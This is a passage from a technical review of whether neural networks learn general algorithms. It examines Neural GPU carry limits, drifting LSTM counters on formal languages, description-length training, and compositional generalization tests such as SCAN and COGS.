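None of this shows that the network behind the 2015 result had a carry limit. Price and colleagues trained new networks, and Kaiser and Sutskever's best one may have handled longer carries. Its perfect score on random sums is poor evidence either way. *Universal Transformers* (2018), published after the criticism, still lists the Neural GPU at 100% on addition with inputs ten times the training length, with a note about its special training schedule but none about carries.

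Tests of this size are still in use. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports perfect length generalization for small transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. The models trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep, then solved 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30 without an error, on each of three tasks. These 2,800 problems per task are enough to rule out an error rate much above one in a thousand. But a binary adder that can't carry across more than 20 columns would still have about a 95% chance of adding 2,800 random pairs of 100-bit numbers correctly. Nested expressions may have no rare hard case comparable to a long carry, but a perfect score can't support a claim about arbitrary depth until someone has looked for one.

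### One design, 1,121 networks

Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different random seeds. For each network, they found the carry length at which it began to get more than half of the sums wrong. Kaiser and Price's published code, *neural-gpu*, includes a typical command for these runs, with 128 filters and up to 100,000 training steps.

The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Another 5.5%, about 60 networks, reached at least 33 digits, and almost none had a limit in between. About 1% of all the networks reached 52 or more, and the best reached 112.

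The same design and training procedure produced Neural GPUs with very different limits, and a randomly chosen one had roughly a one in 18 chance of carrying beyond 30 digits. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that the Neural GPU can add or that it cannot carry, or to report an average over seeds, since hardly any network had a limit near the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split between seeds in the length generalization of transformers that add.

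The usual method of selection would not have found the good networks either. About one in 240,000 random 100-digit sums contains a carry through seven or more further columns, and about one in 24 million contains a carry through nine or more. Networks with carry limits of 8 and 112 would therefore show no visible difference on a test of a few thousand random sums. Someone using that test to choose the best of many runs would most likely pick a network from the larger group.

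The smaller group is better evidence of a carrying procedure than any score on random sums. A 20-digit training sum cannot contain a 33-digit carry, so these networks could carry further than they ever had in training. But even the best network had a limit of 112 digits, which a 100-digit sum with a carry through every column might not have revealed. Price and colleagues estimated from how rare the higher limits were that finding a network able to carry 1,000 digits would take about 200 million runs.

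One possible explanation is loss of precision. If a gate should preserve a value but is set to 0.99 instead of 1, only 13% of the value is left after the 201 rounds of a 100-digit sum. Kaiser and Sutskever stretched and clipped their gates so the gates could reach exactly 0 or 1. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, replaced all the smooth functions in the network with straight-line versions that reach their limits exactly. They also penalized values that went too far past those limits, because training stops adjusting such values. All five training runs with the straight-line functions got nearly every bit right on 200-bit multiplication problems, while networks without them fitted short problems easily but did poorly at that length.

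Precision cannot fully explain the carry limit, because a general fading of stored values would damage all long sums, not only those with long carries. The best of the five improved networks still got 19 of 1,024 random products of 2,000-bit numbers wrong, and most of the five also made a few mistakes on short problems, sometimes even on ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins held that a network has truly inferred an algorithm only if it generalizes to any length without error, and said that theirs had not.

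### A heuristic or an imperfect algorithm

It seems odd to put an adder with a carry limit in the same category as a network that has memorized common sums, though strictly the adder does follow a heuristic. A processor that divides a few rare pairs of numbers wrongly because an internal table is missing some entries still has a division procedure, and engineers would call it faulty.

Research on children's arithmetic describes this more precisely. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew on the subtraction tests of several thousand students. Nearly all of the systematic errors came from procedures that differed only slightly from the correct one, which they call bugs. For example, a student might borrow in every column, perhaps after practicing only on problems that required it. Someone who knows a student's bug can predict which problems the student will get wrong and the exact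 digits of the wrong answers. Slips are unintended and follow no such pattern. By this standard a carry limit looks like a bug, since the errors depend on a definite feature of the problem. Language models make both kinds of error. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes models that add correctly only where looking one digit ahead settles the carry, while Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that the carry errors of larger models look mostly like independent random slips.

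Calling the fault a bug in the school method assumes that the network otherwise follows that method. Suppose one network passes a carry from column to column but loses it after eight, while another works out each digit of the answer separately by looking at a fixed number of columns to its right. If the limits match, the two networks give the same answer to every sum, even though the first follows most of the school method and the second lacks its central idea of passing a carry along. Neither more sums nor the experiment with hard training cases can distinguish them, since that training could have made a carry last longer or a window wider. Hardware engineers have deliberately built adders with this kind of limit. *Variable latency speculative addition* (2008) presents one that is much faster than ordinary adders and wrong on a very small fraction of inputs, along with a reliable version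 that detects and corrects the mistakes.

Kant concluded that the Neural GPU was "more of a mental mathematician than a principled problem solver," partly because nobody can identify a set of its weights that does the carrying. But this shows only that the network is hard to interpret, since a carrying procedure could be spread over many weights. The two groups of seeds are more informative. There is no reason to expect a window learned from 20-digit sums to work across 33 columns, a distance that never occurred in training, whereas a step that passes the carry to the next column can be repeated. The smaller group therefore probably learned some form of this step. Either explanation could still be true of the larger group.

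In a more recent experiment, Kim and No (2026) could identify the rule behind many of the errors. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, they trained small transformers on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers and tested them at the same length, so no failure could be due to longer input. Their networks are masked diffusion models, which start with every digit of the answer blank and can fill in the blanks in any order. These models usually fill in next whichever digit they predict with the most confidence. A network trained with extra weight on digits that were already easy for it got 99.9% of random sums right, but only 2.6% of sums in which at least 28 consecutive columns each added up to 9.

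A second method trained the network on partly completed answers, filled in by order of confidence. This network also got 99.9% of random sums right, and 90.8% of those with the longest runs. Kim and No looked at the digit just above a run of nines, which depends on whether a carry comes through the run. In 751 cases the network filled in this digit before any digit of the run. Each time, it based the carry on that column alone, adding one if the column's own two digits summed to 10 or more and none otherwise. This rule happened to give the right carry, and so the right digit, in 441 cases, but it gave the wrong carry and digit in the other 310.

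Kim and No then had the same network fill in its answers from the units digit upward, without changing its weights or telling it any of the carries. In that order, each written digit shows whether a carry enters the next column. The network got every test sum with a long run right, so it could already do each step of column addition and had failed because of the order in which it wrote the digits. The network from the first method, given the same help, improved only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

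## Counting symbols with recurrent networks

To add long numbers, the Neural GPU must preserve a carry over many steps of computation, and nobody has identified the weights that do this. Counting is a simpler case of the same problem. A network that counts must keep a number intact while it reads hundreds of symbols, and in a small recurrent network that number can be visible in a single stored value.

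### Languages that need a counter or a stack

Researchers usually test counting with formal languages, which are sets of strings. A machine recognizes a language by accepting every string in the set and rejecting all others. One of the simplest languages that require counting is aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains aabb but not aab or abab.

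A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot recognize aⁿbⁿ at every length. If it has ten states, at least two of the eleven strings of zero to ten a's must leave it in the same state, say three a's and seven a's. It then treats whatever follows in the same way, so if it accepts three a's followed by three b's, it also accepts seven a's followed by three b's. A counter solves the problem by adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The machine accepts if the count ends at zero and no a came after a b.

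Recognizing balanced brackets of one type, as in (())(), also takes only one counter, though the count can rise and fall many times and must never drop below zero. With two types of bracket, counters are not enough. Separate counts of round and square brackets balance for both ([]) and ([)], but only ([]) is properly nested. Recognizing properly nested strings of both types takes a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible, so that each closing bracket can be compared with the last one still open.

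### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM has a memory cell c, which it updates at every symbol:

new c = f × old c + i × candidate

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and the candidate is +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell is a counter, and the formula sets no upper limit on the count.

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is similar to the LSTM but simpler. Like the Neural GPU's cells, it uses one gate where the LSTM uses two, making its new state a weighted average of its old state and a candidate. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the new state does too. A thousand different counts in that range would be about 0.002 apart on average, so limited numerical precision restricts how many counts a GRU can distinguish. In *Counting in Language with RNNs*, Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018) found this crowding in a trained GRU, whose state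 moved less with each further a. The steps in their LSTM stayed at about 0.4.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained both kinds of network on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50. They tested each on 1,000 random strings, with n up to 200 for the first language and 150 for the second. They shifted the number of each letter by a random amount from −2 to 2, so most of the strings fell just outside the language. The last column of the table gives the score of a program that rejects every string, assuming all five shifts are equally likely.

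| Language | LSTM | GRU | Rejecting every string |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% | about 80% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% | about 96% |

The GRU's 87% therefore shows very little counting ability. The GRU even failed within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38. Ordinary held-out examples would rarely have exposed this failure, because Weiss and colleagues chose the letter counts of the incorrect training strings independently. If they drew the counts evenly from 1 to 100, only about one incorrect string in a hundred had exactly one b too many.

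The networks' stored values show the difference more directly. When Weiss and colleagues gave the LSTM 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, they could see it using a counting mechanism, even though it misclassified the string. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿcⁿ had two counters. The GRUs had no clear counting dimension.

### Small errors that add up

The LSTM recognized aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that it rejected the correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues explain that the LSTM's gates did not quite reach their limits, so it might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. The random test had shown no errors because its strings were too short for the difference to matter.

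A one-cell counter shows how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose the cell keeps 0.999 of its value at each step, then adds 1 for an a or subtracts 1 for a b, and accepts if it ends within 0.5 of zero. After n a's it holds 1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ). After n b's as well, it holds

−1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)²

| Number of a's, then of b's | Value after the a's | Final value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.96 | −0.10 | accepts |
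| 22 | 21.8 | −0.47 | accepts |
| 23 | 22.7 | −0.52 | rejects |
| 100 | 95.2 | −9.1 | rejects |
| 1,000 | 632.3 | −399.8 | rejects |

For short strings the error is about n²/1,000, so a string ten times as long has an error about a hundred times as large. After 1,000 a's, the counter has lost so much of its count that it accepts 490 b's as a match. Training on strings with up to ten of each letter would do little to correct the error, since the counter gets all of them right.

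El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out when a cell of this kind counts exactly. Let U be the share of its value that the cell keeps, a the amount it adds for an opening bracket, and b the amount it adds for a closing bracket. The cell must end at exactly zero when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, in whatever order they come, and at no other time. Three short strings give three equations:

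- requires b + Ua = 0
- (()) requires b + Ub + U²a + U³a = 0
-() requires b + Ua + U²b + U³a = 0

Subtracting the third equation from the second leaves U(1 − U)(b − a) = 0, which has three solutions. If U = 0, then b = 0, and the cell wrongly accepts a lone closing bracket. If b = a, then U = −1, and it wrongly accepts two opening brackets. That leaves U = 1 and therefore b = −a. The cell's value is then always a × (number of opening brackets − number of closing brackets), so it is right at every length.

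In this network, exact zeros on strings of at most four symbols would guarantee correct counting at any length. But training requires only correct classification, not exact zeros, and a cell with U = 0.999 classifies short strings correctly. El-Naggar and colleagues found that trained cells generally did not meet the two conditions, though cells trained on longer strings came closer. In one version of the task, the network had to classify strings as having more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. All ten networks trained on strings of eight symbols classified their training data perfectly, but on strings of 50 symbols their accuracy averaged 86% and ranged from 67% to 100%.

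LSTMs have the same trouble at greater lengths. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained ten LSTMs on balanced brackets of up to 50 symbols. Nine were perfect on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, and the tenth made one mistake. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-cell LSTMs on the same kind of data and also tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the ten got any of these strings completely right. On a string of 500 opening and 500 closing brackets, LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, because the count reached zero too early. A gate f slightly below 1 would produce this error, as in the one-cell example.

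### Whether a drifting counter has the algorithm

By the strict definition, the LSTM did not learn a general algorithm, since such an algorithm has to be right at every length. But a test on long strings alone would not distinguish the LSTM from the GRU, and they failed for different reasons. The LSTM would count correctly if its steps were equal, whereas no choice of weights would let a GRU count without limit in one stored value. The LSTM's first errors also follow from its method. It accepts one b too many because its count has not quite returned to zero. In this respect, its errors resemble the bugs that Brown and VanLehn found in children's subtraction.

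The drift comes from the weights the LSTM learned, so it is not a performance limit like the Neural Turing Machine's full memory. The LSTM is best described as having learned to count with slightly wrong constants. The number format would be a performance limit, since a counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number stops at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored value. A wider format would raise that limit without changing the procedure.

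Some training runs do produce nearly exact counters. Fun and colleagues trained 20 LSTMs whose gates also take input from the memory cell, on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 10. Two still worked beyond n = 100,000, where the test stopped. To get that far with an allowed error of half a step, a counter's up and down steps can differ by at most about 0.000005 of a step. None of the other 18 worked beyond n = 433. As with the Neural GPU's carries, networks of the same design had very different limits.

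### Choosing networks by description length

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked why training so rarely finds an exact counter. They built an LSTM by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n, then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds. The training strings went up to n = 21. The network that did best on validation strings with n from 22 to 71 failed from n = 73, just beyond the validation range, where it accepted 73 a's followed by 72 b's.

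More training data of the same kind would not have helped much. Each string had a 70% chance of growing by another pair of letters, so the chance of reaching n = 73 was 0.7⁷³, or about one in 200 billion. The hand-built and trained networks fit the training strings almost equally well. A network trained without early stopping fit them slightly better than the hand-built exact counter, because it also learned accidental features of the sample.

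Developers often add a penalty on large weights to discourage this kind of overfitting. For counting, the penalty has the opposite effect. The hand-built LSTM needs weights of 127 and more to push its gates to their limits, so the usual penalties favor the inexact network. Lan, Chemla and Katzir compared this with minimum description length, which scores a network by

bits needed to write down the network + bits needed to write down the data using its predictions

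Description length penalizes complex weights rather than large ones. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.02234, which is small but takes many bits to write as the fraction 1117/50,000, while the larger weights 1/10 and 127 take few. The hand-built counter scored about 3,900 on this measure and the best trained network about 5,900, where lower is better.

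Gradient-based training cannot minimize description length, which changes in jumps, so Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. It repeatedly altered networks at random and kept those with lower description lengths. From 500 strings with n up to 22, the algorithm found a network for aⁿbⁿ with a single counting unit that goes up by exactly 1 for each a and down by exactly 1 for each b. The network is small enough to trace by hand, and they proved that it gives the right predictions for every n. They proved similar results for aⁿbⁿcⁿ and for binary addition.

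The adder is a small network that learned from 400 pairs of small numbers. It reads one column at a time, adds the two bits and the incoming carry to get s, sets the new carry to s/2 rounded down, and outputs s minus twice the new carry. These steps are exact, so a carry can travel through any number of columns. Tests on random sums left open whether the same is true of the Neural GPU.

The search that produced these networks could use simple fractions as weights and rounding down as a built-in operation, which made the task easier. It also failed when there were two types of bracket. A hand-built stack network had a better description-length score than any network the search found, so that failure came from the search rather than the measure.

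Exact solutions are also unstable under ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues started gradient training from exact solutions for three languages, including aⁿbⁿ and balanced brackets. Training moved the networks away from these solutions and worsened their predictions on test strings, with or without a penalty on large weights. Because training can remove an algorithm that a network already has, failure on very long strings is weak evidence that the network's design cannot represent the algorithm.

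### The Chomsky hierarchy study

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) asked whether formal language theory could predict which network designs extrapolate. The hierarchy, which Chomsky proposed in 1956, ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape about as long as the input, which the machine can read and rewrite anywhere. Languages at the top level require a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

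They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from the three lower levels, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The designs included a plain recurrent network, versions with an added stack or tape, an LSTM and a transformer. The score was the average share of output symbols that were correct, and a design passed a task if its best run scored at least 90%. The table shows how many tasks each design passed.

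| Level of task | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (4 tasks) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Context-free (4 tasks) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-sensitive (7 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The recurrent networks' results closely matched the theory. Networks with a stack could reverse a string, and those with a tape could duplicate one. The LSTM's only success above the regular level was sorting a list of numbers with few possible values, which it can do by counting how often each value occurs. Counting does not correspond to a single level of the hierarchy. Weiss and colleagues note that counters can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a context-sensitive language, but not palindromes, which are context-free. The transformer did not match any level, and on long inputs its position codes took values that had not occurred in training.

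Delétang and colleagues call success on such long inputs "strong evidence that the network has learned the 'correct' algorithm." They also looked inside some of the networks and found that, when reversing a string, the stack network put each symbol on the stack until the input ended and then took them off one by one. This is better evidence than the score, which is more lenient than exact match for tasks with long outputs. That leniency affects only a few entries in the table, because most of the passing scores were 100%.

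The table shows only the best runs. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports a new test on the same tasks, with each run counted separately. Of 19 LSTM runs that fit the training lengths, 12 extrapolated, all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. None of the 19 transformer runs that fit the training lengths extrapolated. A new design with a spatial memory extrapolated in 27 of the 30 runs that fit, and it solved five tasks, including reversal and binary addition, that no LSTM or transformer solved.

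Recurrence alone does not guarantee extrapolation. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks to count up to 50 objects and tested them on 51 to 100. The best LSTMs scored perfectly on the test, but three newer recurrent designs, S4, Mamba and RWKV, did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect this is because these designs use simpler state updates, which allow them to train in parallel.

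### Producing an answer and recognizing one

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages, which a machine recognizes by accepting or rejecting strings. Delétang and colleagues instead trained their networks to produce output strings. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue that such experiments support claims about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to recognize 18 languages, including versions of the earlier tasks. As in the earlier study, they trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

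Some of the results differed from those of the earlier study, in which recurrent networks followed moves around a circle of five positions and reported the final position perfectly. When Butoi and colleagues instead gave the network the moves and a final position and asked whether the string was correct, the best network of every type scored 93%. All of them had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Larger networks, more training data and more hard examples did not remove the problem. The recurrent networks' perfect scores on the earlier task show that they can keep track of the position, so their failure here must have another cause.

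Binary addition showed the opposite pattern. The LSTM scored 55.5% when producing the sum, little better than guessing bits, but 92% when judging whether a written sum was correct. Its mistakes in judging were on well-formed sums with wrong answers, so a network could get a similar score by checking little more than the format.

Random incorrect strings are usually too easy to reject in a recognition test, so Butoi and colleagues generated only half of theirs at random and made the other half with a few small changes to correct strings. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses no incorrect strings. Its experiments use only balanced brackets, and after each symbol the network must give the full set of symbols that could legally come next. A network that always gets this set right can also recognize the language, because a string belongs to the language exactly when every symbol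 is legal where it stands.

Suzgun and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2019 and found a clear difference between a task that needs only a counter and one that needs a stack. With one type of bracket, which needs only a counter, their LSTMs were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols. With two types, which need a stack, the best LSTM got 48% of strings right within the training range and 1.5% beyond it, so none of the LSTMs had learned this task even at the training lengths.

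## Carrying out commands in new combinations

The tests of copying, addition and counting mostly made problems longer. Other tests combine familiar parts in new ways. People do this easily with language. For example, someone who has just learned the verb "to dax" can follow the instruction "dax twice." Jerry Fodor and others have argued since the 1980s that neural networks cannot do this, because they learn associations rather than rules for combining things. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small command language called SCAN to test whether modern recurrent networks can.

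### The SCAN commands

In SCAN, a network reads a command and writes the actions that carry it out. The language has 13 words and six actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump and walk | JUMP WALK |
| jump after walk | WALK JUMP |

In SCAN, a phrase can end in "twice" or "thrice," and "and" or "after" can join two phrases. A command can have at most two phrases, so there are exactly 20,910 commands. A few rules translate all of them into actions. For example, the actions for "x twice" are the actions for x performed two times, whatever x is.

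Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 versions of a recurrent network five times and held back different sets of commands for testing. The table shows the average score of the best version in each test.

| Commands held back for testing | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left," which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
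| All combinations with "jump," which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

In the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still carried out about 93% of the rest correctly.

The network did well on "turn left" because it had seen how to use the action, LTURN, in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left," and not because it had learned a rule about new commands. JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump." In a typical run, the network made 45 mistakes on the "turn left" test, all on commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left," a mistake that a network with a general rule for "and" would not make.

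Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data." Baroni's later review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), describes them as generalizing in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way." The networks' stored states fit that description. The state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look" (1 means the same direction), while the state for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbor.

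### A verb that training never combined

The failure on "jump" depended heavily on the training data. SCAN has only three other verbs of the same kind: walk, look and run. A learner cannot easily tell from three examples whether all such verbs combine with "twice" or only those three. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) added more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap," without enlarging the training set. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training, and the test did not change. With enough extra verbs, standard networks got nearly everything right.

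The extra verbs helped only if most of them appeared in several combinations. As the number of extra verbs grew, the network's internal code for "jump" moved closer to the codes for the other verbs, which probably led it to treat them alike. Lake and Baroni had instead added combined "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of these, their network got 38% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88%. They took this slow improvement as a sign that missing information was not the main problem, but the later result suggests that the networks needed more verbs rather than more uses of one verb.

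Without the extra verbs, the failure is easy to reproduce. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small transformers scored zero on the "jump" test at every weight decay setting tried, where weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

Patel and colleagues also trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then continued training it on the original SCAN data. The network did very poorly on "jump" when this second stage updated all the weights, but was nearly perfect when it updated only the parts that encode words and produce the output. Updating all the weights had therefore removed or disrupted a rule that the network could use. Abudy and colleagues similarly found that ordinary training moved exact counters away from their solution.

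Variety in the training data matters for sentence structure too. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) used COGS, a dataset in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, and one test uses them as subjects. A transformer scored 0% on this test. The researchers then added another kind of noun phrase to the training data, such as "a man painting the spaceship." The score rose to 32%, though it varied widely between runs, when the new phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, but was only 0.2% when they appeared just as subjects. Seeing a second kind of phrase in both positions apparently helped the network treat noun phrases as interchangeable.

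Some researchers call such tests unfair, because nothing in training shows that the held-back structure can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people routinely understand sentences whose exact structure they have never met. That is a good reason to want the ability in a network, but a failure is still not strong evidence about the network's design, since the same design can pass the test after training on more varied data.

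### The template missing from the length test

SCAN's length test requires longer action sequences and also a command template that never appears in training. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so a training set that stops at 22 contains no phrase of this form. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that about 80% of the test commands include one. The exact count from SCAN's grammar is 3,144 of 3,920, so a network that could handle any length but not this template would get only the other 776 right and score 19.8%.

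Even when length is not an issue, an ordinary network can put a familiar verb into a familiar template but has serious trouble building a new template from familiar parts. In a follow-up with João Loula, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake and Baroni held back commands containing "around right" from training but kept those with "around left." Everywhere else, "right" behaved exactly as "left" did. The network carried out about 2.5% of the test commands correctly. When they held back only "jump around right" and kept commands such as "walk around right," it scored 98.4%, according to *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019). That paper also presents a specialized network that scored 83% on the harder test.

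### Learning when to stop

A network that writes its answer one action at a time must also learn when to stop, usually by producing a special stop symbol after the last action. If no training answer has more than 22 actions, the network can learn to stop by about the 22nd action, regardless of the command.

Lake and Baroni tested whether networks failed because they ended their answers too early by blocking the stop symbol until the answer had the right length. Their best network improved from 20.8% to 60.2%. Newman and colleagues trained networks without any stop symbol, again supplying the correct length at test time. On the original split, their LSTM scored 16% in the ordinary test, 18% with the stop symbol blocked and 61% when trained without it. Blocking the symbol barely helped, while removing it from training helped a lot, so learning to stop had changed how the LSTM produced the actions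 as well as when it ended its answers.

The LSTM's stored states suggest how training with a stop symbol hurt performance on longer sequences. Once the stop symbol became the most likely output, the state stopped changing, and the network repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones. The state of a network trained without the symbol kept changing. In a separate experiment with two types of bracket and limited nesting, learning to stop made an LSTM's states drift with position in the string, although position didn't affect which bracket should close next. On strings ten times the training length, LSTMs trained without the stop symbol chose the right closing bracket 86% to 98% of the time, and those trained with it 60% to 68%. For translation from German to English, leaving out the stop symbol made no consistent difference.

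Blocking the symbol was enough for Lake and Baroni's best network, a GRU. Newman and colleagues suggest this may be because GRUs count poorly and so are less likely to track the length of their output.

Supplying the length also makes the test easier, because it can replace counting to three. If a command ends with "walk around left thrice," a network can repeat "LTURN WALK" until the tester cuts it off. Newman and colleagues observed their networks finishing commands this way. In 1,512 of the test commands, the missing template comes last in the actions and nowhere else. A network that could do only these and the 776 commands without the template would score

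(1,512 + 776) / 3,920 ≈ 58%

With the length supplied, the reported scores are 61% for the LSTM, 60% for the GRU and 58% for a transformer. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks could apply "thrice" to a new phrase on their own.

### Easier cutoffs and the original one

To separate the effect of length from that of the missing template, Newman and colleagues moved the cutoff so that training included longer answers and more examples of the template. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) used the same cutoffs to test transformers that had to end their answers by themselves. They replaced the usual position codes with relative ones, which mark the distance between two symbols instead of each symbol's position. The table shows median exact-match accuracy over five runs.

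| Network | Length supplied | Cutoff 22 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained to stop | No | 16% | 8% | 61% | 60% | 85% |
| LSTM, trained without a stop symbol | Yes | 61% | 57% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Transformer, ordinary position codes | No | 0% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 0% |
| Transformer, relative position codes | No | 20% | 12% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with one layer applied repeatedly | No | 20% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

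At a cutoff of 30, changing only the position codes raised the transformer's accuracy from 24% to 100%. The earlier failure at that cutoff was therefore not evidence that transformers cannot learn to carry out longer commands.

At the original cutoff, relative codes raised the score to only 20%, close to the 19.8% of test commands that lack the template missing from training. A cutoff of 24 adds to the training set the eight commands that consist of the template alone, such as "walk around left thrice," but none that join it to another phrase. The transformers then scored 12%, and 12.5% of the remaining test commands lack the template. These matches suggest that the networks handled the extra length but failed on nearly every command with the template. Csordás and colleagues also conclude that the networks have trouble with unseen combinations of rules.

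This failure is better evidence about whether the networks learned rules than the original 20.8% was. The training set included "thrice" after many other phrases and "walk around left" in many other commands. A rule that repeats any phrase three times would cover the new case. The networks seem instead to have learned how "thrice" works in each template they saw, which is enough for a perfect score once all the templates are in the training set.

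Larger models still have this difficulty. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open-weight language models on the original length split. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 18%. Rewarding the models for whole answers instead of single symbols raised both scores to about 23%. However, Newman and colleagues mention a system that scores 100% on the split by having a network search for SCAN's grammar instead of writing the actions itself.

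### New combinations that compute old functions

Success on new combinations can also be misleading, because a combination with new wording can do the same thing as one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using networks that apply several functions in sequence to a string of letters. They trained the networks on some orders of the functions and tested them on others.

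Suppose one function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent letter, and a third sorts the letters. Applied in that order to "banana," they give "aaa," then "a," then "a." Finding the most frequent letter first, then sorting and then keeping the vowels also gives "a." The two orders agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, though not on "bobby," where the first gives "o" and the second gives nothing. A network that has learned the first order can therefore get many answers right for the second without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues call such orders composition equivalent. They measure the overlap between training and test as

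number of test orders with an equivalent in training / number of test orders

Pruthi and colleagues first removed the overlap by using six functions that each replaced every letter according to its own random table, so different orders almost always gave different results. Small transformers trained only on final answers scored 0% on new orders, even with just two functions. A larger, 12-layer transformer did no better. The researchers then added a function that does nothing. Applying table A, nothing and table B gives the same result as applying A, B and nothing, so most test orders now had an equivalent in training. The networks became nearly perfect, although the task still seemed to require handling unseen combinations.

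With six ordinary string functions, accuracy rose from almost 0% when training and test shared no equivalents to roughly 80% when they shared all of them. The low end is harder to interpret because Pruthi and colleagues counted two orders as equivalent if they gave the same output on just 1% of strings, then chained such pairs into 14 groups. Holding back a whole group therefore removes much related training material, not just near-duplicates. When they counted only orders that agreed on at least 95% of strings, the networks still scored 84% with no shared groups. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the weaker overlaps that remained, but that experiment alone cannot rule out some real recombination. The letter tables are stronger evidence because the networks failed there without any such grouping.

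Networks trained to write out the result of each function did much better. They stayed nearly perfect on new orders of the letter tables, where there were no equivalents to exploit. But they too got worse when a function's position or neighboring functions differed between training and the test, which Pruthi and colleagues call a shift in module coverage. With the ordinary string functions, these networks also sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate results, as Qwen3-32B did on addition in Barman and colleagues' tests. With the letter tables, the final answers were right exactly as often as the steps.

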